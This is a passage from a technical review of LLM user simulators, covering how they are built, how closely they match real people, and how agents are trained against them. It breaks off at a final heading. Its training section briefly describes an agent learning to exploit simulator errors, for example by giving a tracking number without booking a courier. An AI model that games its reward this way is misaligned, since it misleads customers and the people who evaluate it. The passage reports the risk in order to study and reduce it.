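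Profiles caused new problems when the researchers assigned them at random to τ-bench tasks. One customer had to cancel two named reservations, but the model, following her terse profile, wrote only that the agent should cancel them "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. Another customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but the model, following a hesitant person's profile, agreed to cancel straight away. Real customers do write vague messages, so the first failure is evidence about the agent. In the second, the simulated customer didn't follow its instructions, and the agent failed the task because it did what the customer asked.

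On average, the profiles lowered the agent's success rate by just over three points in each domain. This is weak evidence that realistic users are harder to serve, because the results varied widely between customer models. With gpt-oss-20b, the rate rose 7 points on airline tasks and fell 15 on retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall to this model ignoring its profile instructions. If so, something other than the profiles can change the success rate by several times the average effect.

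WildChat's users are also mostly young and well educated, and they were talking to a chatbot, often about entertainment or software. They may write differently to a shop that owes them money. A shop with its own records would do better to extract profiles from those. To vary its simulated users, *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) instead learns a numerical representation of each user, which it can use to copy the profiles of people in the data or generate new ones.

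### Training a model on users' messages

The role-played users described so far all rely on a model trained as an assistant. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM, to predict what the user writes. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, which had learned from general text but had no training as an assistant, on about 344,000 WildChat conversations. A conversation with three user messages gives four training examples. In the first three, the model learns to write each user message from the conversation up to that point, and in the fourth it learns to produce a marker that ends the conversation.

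UserLM also receives an intent, a general summary that GPT-4o wrote for each conversation. The intent lets a developer direct the model to a particular task. It is general because the model copied details from fully detailed intents into its messages, whereas a general summary leaves the wording and the order of information to the model.

The researchers used perplexity to measure how well each model predicted real users' messages. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each word or part of a word, so lower is better. On conversations from PRISM, a dataset that UserLM had not trained on, UserLM had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 20.8 for the best of the other models. Starting the training from an assistant model instead of a general one gave worse results, and the larger assistant gave worse results than the smaller one.

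Six further tests compared UserLM with GPT-4o in the user's role:

| Test | GPT-4o | UserLM | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Overlap with the wording of the intent (lower is better) | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1, out of 100) | 1 | 64 | – |
| Rated human by an AI-text detector | 3% | 80% | 90% |
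| Declining to answer its own question | 39% | 94% | – |
| Keeping to its goal when offered another topic | 71% | 95% | – |

The F1 score in the third row is low if the simulator either misses real endings or stops too soon.

UserLM is better at sounding and behaving like a user, but it is harder to control. When it brought programming and mathematics problems to a GPT-4o assistant, the assistant scored 57% on average, compared with 75% when GPT-4o played the user. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic. But UserLM conveyed only about 76% of the information in the problem, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and it added demands of its own at a rate of 44%, compared with 1%. For example, it might ask for a function to be called "rabbit" or forbid the use of a standard command. The assistant may therefore have scored lower partly because the problems it received were harder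 or incomplete.

In τ-bench, an agent could fail because the simulated customer invented a request. For example, if the customer also asked for a new delivery address and the agent changed it, the final database would no longer match the answer key. UserLM suits open-ended practice better. Suh and colleagues found that an assistant trained with a fine-tuned user model outperformed assistants trained with role-played users.

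Prompting did better in another comparison. In *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026), a language model judged how well each simulated message fitted the conversation, and gave GPT-4o 81 and UserLM 45. It also rated GPT-4o's messages as much more authentic, the opposite of what the AI-text detector found, so the judge may be biased towards the way assistants write. To improve control over the simulator, the paper gives it a short directive for each turn.

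### When the old agent's faults become the user's personality

Suppose the shop's old agent asked the kettle customer for her order number three times, and she lost her temper. A model reads the whole conversation and describes her as "easily frustrated". The shop then gives that description to a simulator and uses it to test a new agent, which finds the order at once. The simulated customer gets angry anyway, because the description records her annoyance with the old agent as a permanent trait.

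*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) explains this as an error about cause and effect. A label taken from a complete conversation depends partly on what the old agent did, so a simulator that receives the label at the start acts on information about that agent's later behavior.

In their example, a shop assistant recommends one of two items. Customers buy the good item 80% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. Researchers label these conversations "buys" or "leaves" and train a simulator to act out the label. A new agent always recommends the good item, so its real success rate would be 80%. But half of the simulated customers are still labelled "leaves", so they leave whichever item the agent recommends. The simulated success rate stays at 50% and doesn't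 reflect the improvement.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a general formula for the error. Write z for the label, h for the conversation so far, u for the user's message and a for the agent's reply. The simulator's probability for a whole conversation, divided by its true probability, is the average over possible labels of

∏ P_old(z | h, u) / P_old(z | h, u, a)

where the product runs over the turns and P_old is the probability in the old agent's conversations. In the example there is one turn. Before the agent's reply, the chance of the label "buys" is 0.5, and after a good recommendation it is 0.8. The ratio is 0.625, so the simulator produces this successful conversation only 62.5% as often as it should. If the agent's replies have no influence on the label, every ratio is 1 and the error disappears.

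The researchers propose three remedies:

1. Use only traits that existed before the conversation, such as the customer's goal or her general level of patience.
2. Have the simulator predict the user's state at each turn from the conversation so far, and then write a message to fit it.
3. Tell the simulator what kind of agent it is talking to, for example by including the agent's instructions in its training data.

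With the first two, a tester can specify a customer with little patience but can't guarantee that she will get angry. The tester loses some control, but the test can measure how well the agent calms people down only if the agent's behaviour affects her anger.

Tennenholtz and colleagues trained simulators on people's conversations with nine footwear-shopping assistants and tested them on four others. With a very terse assistant, real users expressed negative sentiment 12% of the time. A simulator trained on whole-conversation labels did so 27% of the time and wrote more than twice as many words per message as real users. A simulator that used the second and third remedies matched the real users almost exactly on both measures.

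On WildChat, the second remedy alone had mixed results. Simulated conversations averaged 4.8 turns, much closer to the real average of 4.3 than the 7.4 produced with whole-conversation labels. But 21% of simulated users wrote highly detailed requests, compared with 11.5% of real users, and simulated users refined their requests step by step much less often.

A simpler precaution is to limit what the profile writer can see. *TRACER* (2026) extracts personality and goals from the early part of each business conversation and hides the outcome, such as whether the customer left contact details. The old agent may still influence the profile, because the early part can include its first replies. UserLM's intents are more exposed to this influence because GPT-4o wrote them after reading whole conversations, so they could include requests that the user made only because of something the assistant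 said.

Hand-written instructions can have the same fault, even if the developer uses no records. If the developer writes only that a customer is upset, the model may keep playing her as upset however well the agent treats her. The developer can avoid this by also writing down what upset her and what would put it right.

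## Checking whether a user simulator behaves like people

A simulated customer can write believable messages and still tell the agent more than a real customer would, or praise work that a real one would reject. To find such differences, researchers give people and simulators the same tasks and compare the conversations. Some compare averages over many conversations, which measures population fidelity. Others compare each simulated user with the person it represents, which measures individual fidelity.

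### People in the customer's role

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States and gave them the instructions that the simulator normally receives. Three people attempted each of the 165 customer-service tasks, producing 495 conversations with an agent running on GPT-5.2. Then 31 language models played the customer on the same tasks with the same agent.

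In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the participant in eight.

The researchers measured such differences along four dimensions:

- **Communication style** includes message length, politeness and repetition. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, and GPT-4o did so in 1%. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of messages, compared with 15% for people.
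- **Information pattern** measures how much users disclose and how early. The fine-tuned user model UserLM gave 4.8 identifying details per message, compared with 2.6 for people.
- **Clarification** covers doubt, certainty, questions and pushback. GPT-4o expressed doubt twice as often as people did. UserLM rarely did, and it expressed certainty ten times as often as people.
- **Error reaction** covers emotional language, accusations and changes of plan. GPT-4o suggested trying something else in 19% of messages, compared with 8% for people, who were more likely to accuse the agent of being useless.

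For each trait, the researchers compared the simulator's rate M with the human rate H using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

If 10% of people's messages have a trait and 30% of the simulator's do, the score is 100 × 20/40, or 50. Equal rates score 100. A dimension's score is the average over its traits.

The coefficient depends on how the researcher describes the trait. If 10% of people's messages and 30% of the simulator's are polite, counting the messages that aren't polite (90% and 70%) gives a score of 87.5 for the same difference in behaviour.

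A simulator can also match the average behavior of real users without matching how individuals behave. Suppose one real customer in ten is angry in every message and the rest never are. A simulator that makes every customer angry in one message out of ten has the same overall rate of angry messages and scores 100, but an agent tested on it would never meet a customer who stays angry.

### Satisfaction ratings and the User-Sim Index

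After each conversation, the participants answered a survey about whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, and whether they would use it again. Language models rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was close to average, overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

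People also disagreed with τ-bench's check of the final database. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The human ratings aren't necessarily right, since a customer can't see the database and may not notice that the agent exchanged the wrong lamp. But the check doesn't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal.

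Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined their measurements in the User-Sim Index:

USI = (style + information + clarification + error reaction + ratings + outcomes) / 6

The ratings score is 100 × (1 − the average absolute difference from people's answers), with every answer rescaled to between 0 and 1. The outcomes score is 100 × (1 − outcome calibration error). It is higher when the agent's success rates with simulated customers are closer to its success rates with people.

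The highest-scoring simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. The three groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which is roughly how high a perfect simulator could score.

| Component | People compared with people | Best of 31 simulators | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 60.8 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 88.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 83.1 | 74.5 |
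| Error reaction | 93.5 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 78.3 | 74.3 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 91.9 | 88.1 |

A different simulator has the best score in each row. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people on outcomes as closely as another group of people did, but its index was only 60.3 because it behaved so differently from people in other ways. A developer who only needs realistic success rates might still prefer it to DeepSeek-V3.1, so the separate scores are more useful than the index.

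A model's general capability did not reliably predict its score on the index. More capable GPT models tended to score higher, but other families showed no such pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. UserLM scored 62.0, although it had beaten GPT-4o on most of its developers' tests. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent, and τ-bench's instructions may suit it badly because they are far more detailed than the intents it was trained on.

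Most of the general-purpose simulators were easier to serve than people. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The researchers tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic customer by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and it showed less emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

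### What the human comparison leaves open

The human participants were also playing assigned roles, so the index measures how closely a model playing a customer resembles a person playing one. Real customers may be more persistent or more irritable than the participants, because someone who has never owned the air purifier has little reason to argue about the refund.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also used GPT-5 to discard human conversations in which the participant had played the role badly, for example by inventing facts. This removes careless work but may also remove some of the confusion that makes people hard to serve. In a check, the filter rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that one researcher judged acceptable.

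The error-reaction score is the least certain of the four behavioural scores because it counts words and phrases anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. The researchers repeated part of the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and five simulators ranked in roughly the same order. They had no human conversations with that agent, so they couldn't test whether people would have behaved differently with it.

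### Agreement with people's ratings of assistants

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project, gave participants more freedom to pursue their own goals. Its 107 crowdworkers chose a maths problem to work through with a tutor or a document to write, sometimes on their own topic. They held 909 conversations with nine assistants and rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the same users with the same assistants, and a language model rated the simulated conversations.

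Adding a profile of the user raised the Spearman correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, compared with more than five dollars for a human one.

These correlations describe groups of conversations. Dou and colleagues averaged the ratings for each assistant at each of three difficulty levels, or for each of three document types, giving 27 groups of about 17 conversations. Averaging removes much of the variation between people, and that variation was large. Among pairs of people who used the same assistant for the same document topic, 42% rated the interaction more than one point apart. In 35% of the tutoring pairs, only one person reached the correct answer. A simulator can therefore predict an assistant's average rating without predicting what any particular user will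 think of it.

The rating model accounts for part of the remaining disagreement. When it rated the real conversations, its ratings had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. A simulator that reproduced every conversation exactly would therefore get correlations no higher than these with this rater.

For tutoring, the best profile described only how the student interacted, such as how often she asked for clarification. Imitating writing style alone made little difference on either task. A simulator used to compare assistants may therefore need realistic questions and feedback much more than realistic typing errors.

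The correlations may be too high for two reasons. First, Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the conversation that the simulator would re-enact, so a profile may carry over the effects of a poor assistant, as it did for the "easily frustrated" kettle customer. Second, people in the document task gave similar ratings to all the assistants except two weak Phi-3 models, so a simulator could achieve a fairly high correlation mainly by giving those two low ratings.

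### Simulators damaged on purpose

A measure of fidelity should fall when someone makes the simulator worse. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether existing measures fall in this way. They took records of real users who worked with agents on web apps, games, designs and other projects. A language model wrote a profile of each user, and GPT-5.6 Terra used the profile to play that user with a new agent, beginning with the user's real first message. The researchers ran each session with the normal simulator and again with one of ten planted faults.

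They tested whether three earlier sets of measures could detect the faults. One set came from SimulatorArena. Another, VISTA, checks whether the simulated user is consistent with its profile, and SWE-Together checks whether it makes the same requests as the real user. The table lists the faults each set detected.

| Planted fault | What the simulated user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
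|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one agent's errors and praises it more | No | No | No |
| Inherited dissatisfaction | Stays critical because the original agent disappointed the real user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts results with errors or missing parts | Yes | No | No |
| Early stopping | Stops after at most half the real user's number of turns | No | No | Yes |
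| Early disclosure | States every requirement in the first two messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong goal | Steers the agent towards a different product | No | Yes | No |
| Forgotten requirements | Stops insisting on the user's conditions | No | No | Yes |
| Changed writing style | Writes, for example, like a bureaucrat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong language | Switches language after the first message | Yes | Yes | No |
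| Debugging for the agent | Diagnoses faults and proposes fixes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A set of measures counted as detecting a fault if any one of its scores fell by a statistically reliable amount. This rule is lenient because the score that falls may have little to do with the fault. When the simulated user approved broken work, SimulatorArena's score for writing style fell slightly, which counted as detection, but its rating of the agent rose by one point out of ten. A developer who looked only at the rating would have concluded that the agent had improved.

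### Rankings, populations and individual sessions

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own suite, which compares simulated and real users at three levels and detected all ten faults.

The first level asks whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users. A language model labels each user's reactions. Accepting work or ending the session adds a point, and correcting or rejecting work subtracts one. Each agent's total, divided by the number of labels, determines its rank. The suite compares the two rankings using Kendall's τ:

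τ = (pairs of agents in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Nine agents form 36 pairs. If the rankings agree on 30 pairs and disagree on 6, τ is (30 − 6)/36, or 0.67. A simulator will score badly on this measure if its feedback doesn't depend on the agents' work. For example, one simulated user asked two agents for a logo and banner. The first agent made the images and the second only wrote prompts for an image generator, but the user told both that the result was perfect.

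The second level compares the populations of real and simulated users on what they do, how they write, how they react to errors and how much of the information they supply. To score what users do, the suite compares each kind of action's share of real and simulated users' messages and adds up the smaller shares. Suppose 30% of real users' messages report a bug, 40% ask for a refinement and 30% tell the agent to carry on, while the simulator's shares are 10%, 40% and 50%. The score is 10 + 40 + 30, or 80.

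The measure of reactions to errors is lenient. It takes the rate of negative feedback after an error, subtracts the rate at other times, and compares this difference between real and simulated users:

score = 100 × (1 − |Δ_simulated − Δ_real| / 2)

If real users complain 60% of the time after an error and 20% of the time otherwise, the difference, Δ_real, is 0.4. A simulator that complains equally often in both cases has a Δ of 0 but still scores 80.

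At the third level, a language model compares each simulated session with the real one. It checks whether the simulated user kept the same goal, requirements and persona, which includes writing style and standards for judging the work. One real user repeatedly asked for an image in 8K resolution. The simulated user had this requirement in its profile, but when it noticed that the image was much smaller, it said the image would do for WhatsApp.

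The levels detected different faults. Favouritism lowered the agreement between rankings, but no individual-session score fell reliably. Early stopping lowered the individual-session scores for goals and requirements but raised the population scores. The normal simulator's conversations were longer than those of real users, so stopping early made their average length more realistic.

### How much the ten detections prove

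The researchers who chose the ten faults also designed the suite that detected them, partly in response to what the earlier measures had missed. Several of the faults correspond directly to one of the suite's scores. For example, the suite checks whether users keep their requirements, so it should detect a simulator that forgets them. The result shows that the suite works for these faults, but it might not detect ten faults chosen by someone else. The earlier measures were also at a disadvantage because Dou and colleagues had developed theirs for tutoring and document writing.

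Some of the detections were narrow. Under favouritism, τ fell by 0.04 on the new suite's ranking and by 0.03 on SimulatorArena's, but only the first fall was statistically reliable, so the lead of ten to six exaggerates the difference between the suites on this fault. The earlier measures' failures are more convincing than the new suite's perfect score, because some of those measures rated a damaged simulator higher than a normal one, whichever rival suite is used for comparison.

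The new suite is also much better at detecting a fault across hundreds of sessions than at identifying which sessions contain it. The researchers pooled five faults that affect individual users and measured how well each score separated damaged sessions from normal ones. The best score, for persona, ranked a normal session above a damaged one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A cut-off strict enough to reject 95% of the damaged sessions would also reject 90% of the normal ones.

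Population scores can miss a fault that affects only some users. The score for users' actions always separated the damaged population from the normal one when every simulated user in the damaged population approved broken work, but when only half did, the damaged population usually scored higher than the normal one. The normal simulator probably complained more than real users do, so adding undemanding users brought its average closer to real users' average.

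Human raters also had trouble finding the faults. When shown a normal and a damaged session, they identified the damaged one 56% of the time. They reached only 68% even when the user had switched language, which suggests they may not have understood what to look for. Their results give little support to either the suite or its alternatives.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six undamaged simulators on 351 sessions by 348 real users, who wrote in 23 languages. Three used the researchers' own profile method.

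| Simulator | Agent rankings | Population | Individual sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' profiles, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena method, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Researchers' profiles, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Researchers' profiles, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to simulate users | 27 | 82 | 61 |

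No simulator led at every level. Terra was the most faithful to individual users but ranked agents less accurately than the SimulatorArena method. The difference in ranking accuracy is uncertain because there were only nine agents. The SimulatorArena method's τ of 0.67 and Sonnet 5's 0.44 correspond to ordering 30 and 26 pairs of agents correctly. The same language model labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so any mistake it made consistently on both would count as agreement.

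### Checking a simulator before using it

Suppose the online shop has built a simulated customer and wants to know whether to rely on it. These studies suggest the following procedure:

1. **State the intended use.** To choose between two agents, the shop needs a simulator that ranks them as customers would. To predict how many returns an agent will resolve, it needs realistic success rates. It should decide in advance how large an error it can accept.

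2. **Collect matched human sessions.** People and simulated customers should attempt the same tasks with the same agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend a small set that covers every type of task and includes easy and hard ones. The shop should have at least two groups of people attempt them, because a simulator's score means little until the shop knows how closely people match one another. It should also keep the conversations it uses to improve the simulator separate from those it uses to check it.

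3. **Compare rankings, populations and individuals.** The shop should report the three results separately. For individuals, it should compare what each customer wanted before the conversation, since later choices may depend on the agent. One real user in the planted-fault study asked for ideas for a video channel and chose alternate history from the agent's suggestions. The simulated user, talking to another agent, chose internet mysteries. The new suite marked this as a major change of goal, but a real person who received different suggestions might also have chosen differently.

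4. **Plant known faults.** Someone who did not choose the measures should damage the simulator in ways that matter for its intended use, such as making it accept a refund when the customer needs a replacement. The shop should check that the relevant score falls, and try the fault in a tenth of the customers as well as in all of them. In the planted-fault study, samples of 10 sessions revealed universal approval of broken work 85% of the time, and samples of 50 did so 99% of the time. That comparison used about 5,000 real sessions as its reference, so a shop with fewer would need to expect less certain results.

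5. **Repeat the check for each user group.** A simulator may match customers on average while misrepresenting those who write in a second language or a regional dialect. The participants in the τ-bench study all lived in the United States and 89% mainly spoke English, so its scores are little help to a shop with customers elsewhere. A group that makes up 5% of customers would contribute only about 10 of 200 randomly chosen human sessions, too few for a reliable comparison, so the shop would have to recruit more people from that group.

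## Training an agent against simulated users

A developer who trains an agent on simulated conversations wants the agent to do well with real people. The agent may instead learn to do well only with its simulated users, and its training score would rise in either case.

### The training loop

Suh and colleagues used a typical loop. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The software draws 64 intents, each a short summary of what a real user once wanted from a chatbot.
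2. For each intent, the agent holds five separate conversations with the user simulator, which receives the intent. A conversation ends when the simulator produces a stop marker or after five exchanges.
3. Two language models read each conversation alongside the intent and rate the agent's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average rating is the reward.
4. The training algorithm compares the five conversations that share an intent. It makes the agent's words more probable if they came from the better conversations and less probable if they came from the worse ones.

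For a conversation with reward r, the size and direction of the update depend on

advantage = (r − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the five conversations score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the average is 7 and the standard deviation is about 1.41. The best conversation has an advantage of about 1.41 and the worst about −1.41. The update changes the agent but not the simulator.

This comparison of conversations is fair only if their users are equally demanding. An impatient user might lower one conversation's score even if the agent replied well, so Suh and colleagues gave the simulated user the same persona in all five conversations in the group.

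A full run took about 300 steps, or roughly 100,000 conversations, and used eight processors for three days. Two processors trained the agent, two ran the simulator and four ran the judges.

Some tasks don't need a language model as the judge. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight environments in which most of the rewards follow fixed rules. In one, the simulated user has a secret object or event in mind, and the agent asks questions until it can guess the answer. A good question earns no points, even though it may make the winning guess possible. When the researchers credited each turn only with the points it earned, training collapsed.

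Their best method gave every turn the same credit and scored the whole conversation by

R = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

where r₁ is the number of points earned in the first turn and γ is 0.8. A point earned in the third turn therefore counts as 0.64. With this score, an agent with eight billion parameters averaged 0.57 across the environments, compared with 0.51 when the researchers simply added up the points. The formula rewards agents that finish sooner, so a developer who used it for customer service would need to check that the agent still asks enough questions.

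### How wrong replies and wrong scores add up

The loop can go wrong if the simulated user replies unrealistically or the judge scores the conversation inaccurately. In the online shop's case, a simulated customer might accept a refund that a real one would refuse. Even if the customer behaves realistically, the judge might give 9 out of 10 to a friendly conversation in which the agent forgot to book the courier.

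Total variation distance can be used to bound the damage from simulated users' wrong replies. It is the largest difference between the probabilities two sources assign to the same set of replies. Suppose the agent asks for an order number. Real customers give it 80% of the time, change the subject 15% and leave 5%. For simulated customers, the figures are 85%, 10% and 5%, so the distance is 0.05.

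Let ε be the largest such distance at any point in any conversation, and H the number of replies the simulator supplies. Then, for every agent,

|success rate in simulation − success rate with people| ≤ H · ε

To see why, imagine running a real and a simulated conversation side by side. At each turn, we can pair the replies so that they are identical with probability at least 1 − ε. The conversations therefore diverge with probability at most ε per turn, or Hε over all H turns. Conversations that never diverge have the same outcome, so the success rates differ by at most Hε.

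Choosing between agents can double the error. The simulated success rate may be too high by Hε for the winning agent and too low by the same amount for a rejected one, so the agent that does best in simulation may have a real success rate up to 2Hε below the rejected agent's. If ε is 0.05 and the simulator supplies five replies, the error for a single agent can reach 25 percentage points and the loss from choosing the wrong agent can reach 50. For example, two agents that each succeed with 70% of simulated customers could succeed with 45% and 95% of real ones.

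These limits are too loose to guarantee that the gains training usually produces will carry over to real people. For a ten-point lead in simulation to guarantee any lead with people over five replies, ε would have to be below 0.01. At that level, even the best possible detector, given equal numbers of real and simulated replies, would identify the source correctly no more than 50.5% of the time.

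In practice the damage is usually smaller, because the calculation assumes that every wrong reply changes the outcome and that all the changes favour the same agent. If the simulator leaves out a typing error, the outcome may not change, and a simulated customer who is too patient may help both agents equally. The result therefore doesn't show that simulated training fails, but a developer can't infer that an agent will succeed with people from simulated replies that individually look nearly right.

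If the judge's average score for a conversation can also be wrong by up to δ, on a scale from 0 to 1, the limits become Hε + δ and 2(Hε + δ). With δ at 0.05, they rise to 30 and 60 points. A better simulator reduces ε but not δ.

### Why the simulator can get worse during training

A developer can measure ε only on conversations that people have already had, usually with older agents. Suh and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their simulator on conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. As a new agent changes, it writes replies unlike those of the older models, and the simulator has to continue conversations unlike those in its training data.

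The agent also learns to exploit the simulator's mistakes during training. If simulated customers leave satisfied whenever a reply contains a tracking number, the agent will learn to supply one, whether or not it has booked a courier. This resembles over-optimisation of a reward model, except that the errors are in the simulated user's replies.

As one remedy, Suh and colleagues suggest starting each practice conversation from a real one and simulating only the next turn or two. With a single simulated reply and an ε of 0.05, the first limit falls from 25 points to 5. But the agent may not learn to ask a question whose benefit appears only three turns later. Another remedy is to let people talk to the partly trained agent and retrain the simulator on those conversations, though this brings back some of the cost of human data.

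### An experiment that varied only the simulator

Suh and colleagues trained copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same judges and algorithm but different simulators. The four main simulators all used one 14-billion-parameter model:

- A plain role-played user wrote every message itself.
- Another role-played user began with a real person's opening message.
- A third also received a random persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.
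- A fine-tuned user model, trained on about 269,000 WildChat conversations, continued from a real opening message.

Then 283 people tested the agents, including the untrained agent and those trained with the plain role-played user and the fine-tuned model. Each person received a type of writing task (a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement) and picked a topic from a list. They worked with two unlabelled agents side by side for at least five turns. At each turn they chose the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply.

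| Agents compared by people | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned model, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned model, against plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the plain role-played user produced no detectable improvement. Training with the fine-tuned model produced a modest improvement, with the untrained agent still winning about 42% of the comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. Participants often described the agent trained with the fine-tuned model as more personal and better at following the conversation, though some found it long-winded. They often found the agent trained with the role-played user thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

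The two trained agents differed both in fine-tuning and in whether they had practised on real opening messages, so the human trial can't show how much each difference contributed. Each agent also came from a single training run, and the intervals don't account for variation between runs.

Automated tests help with both problems. WildBench contains 1,024 real conversations that were kept out of the training data. The agent writes only the last reply, and three language models that were not used as judges in training check it against about 11 requirements.

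| Simulator used in training | Win rate over untrained agent | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | – | 51.1% |
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play, real opening | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play, real opening and personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| The same with a newer 32-billion-parameter model | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned, 7 billion parameters | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned, 14 billion parameters | 68.4% | 61.5% |
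| Fine-tuned, 32 billion parameters | 75.0% | 64.8% |

Real openings helped, and fine-tuning the simulator helped further. The agent trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned model beat the one trained with role-play and real openings 60% of the time. The four main simulators ranked in the same order when Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with an agent half the size, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to a lucky training run.

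Personas made little difference. The agent trained with personas beat the one trained with real openings alone in 51.0% (±2.8 points) of direct comparisons. Using a larger model to play the user also had little effect. The agent trained with a 32-billion-parameter user model won 53.3% (±2.7 points) of comparisons against one trained with a 14-billion-parameter model of the same generation.

The largest fine-tuned model was clearly the best trainer, and the two smaller ones were about equal. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger fine-tuned model predicts real users' messages more accurately, whereas a larger role-playing assistant is mainly more fluent.

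Training with the fine-tuned model instead of plain role-play raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing but made no reliable difference in mathematics or coding. The human trial used only writing tasks, so its 58% figure may be too high for other kinds of tasks.

Suh and colleagues also trained an agent without a simulator. It wrote single replies to real, recorded conversations, and the judges scored each reply. On WildBench, this agent did as well as the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator and beat the agents trained with the three role-played users of that size. The benchmark favours this agent because the test has the same form as its training. In full simulated conversations, the agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored one or two points higher out of 100. The human trial didn't include the agent trained without a simulator.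 A developer who has enough real conversations to fine-tune a simulator should therefore try this simpler method first.

### Testing with simulators the agent has not met

Suh and colleagues then paired each agent with every simulator, including a second fine-tuned model that no agent had trained with. They built it from later conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. The scores below are out of 100 and can't be compared across rows, because some simulated users are easier to please.

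| Simulated user in the test | Untrained agent | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned model | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned model | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The three agents look equally good when tested only with the plain role-played user, but their scores range from 73.0 to 82.8 with the second fine-tuned model. The agent trained with the first fine-tuned model also did best with every role-played user, including those used to train the other agents.

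When the fine-tuned model played the user, the agent trained with it had a lead over an agent trained with role-play and real openings, and that lead grew with each turn. The gap hardly changed over the conversation when the user was role-played. This fits the calculation above, in which each additional reply gives the simulator another chance to mislead the agent.

Suh and colleagues propose testing agents with an unfamiliar simulator as a cheap substitute for a human trial. Their test ranked the agents correctly but exaggerated the benefit of training. The agent trained with plain role-play gained 12 points with the unfamiliar simulator, while people saw no improvement. One likely reason is that the test conversations covered more kinds of task than the human trial. Another is that the judges from training apparently also scored this test, so the agent could keep any points it had gained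 by learning what those judges scored highly.

Researchers knew long before language models were used to simulate users that testing an agent with the simulator it was trained on can be misleading. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) found that a dialogue system trained with a poor simulator could do well with that simulator and fail with a better one.

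The same problem makes one of the *UserRL* results hard to interpret. When Qian and colleagues tested agents with GPT-4o as the simulated user, those that had also trained with GPT-4o generally did better than those trained with the cheaper Qwen3-32B. GPT-4o may be a better simulator for training, or the agents may just have adapted to its particular behavior. A test with a third simulator could have distinguished these explanations.

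### A poor fidelity score and a good training result

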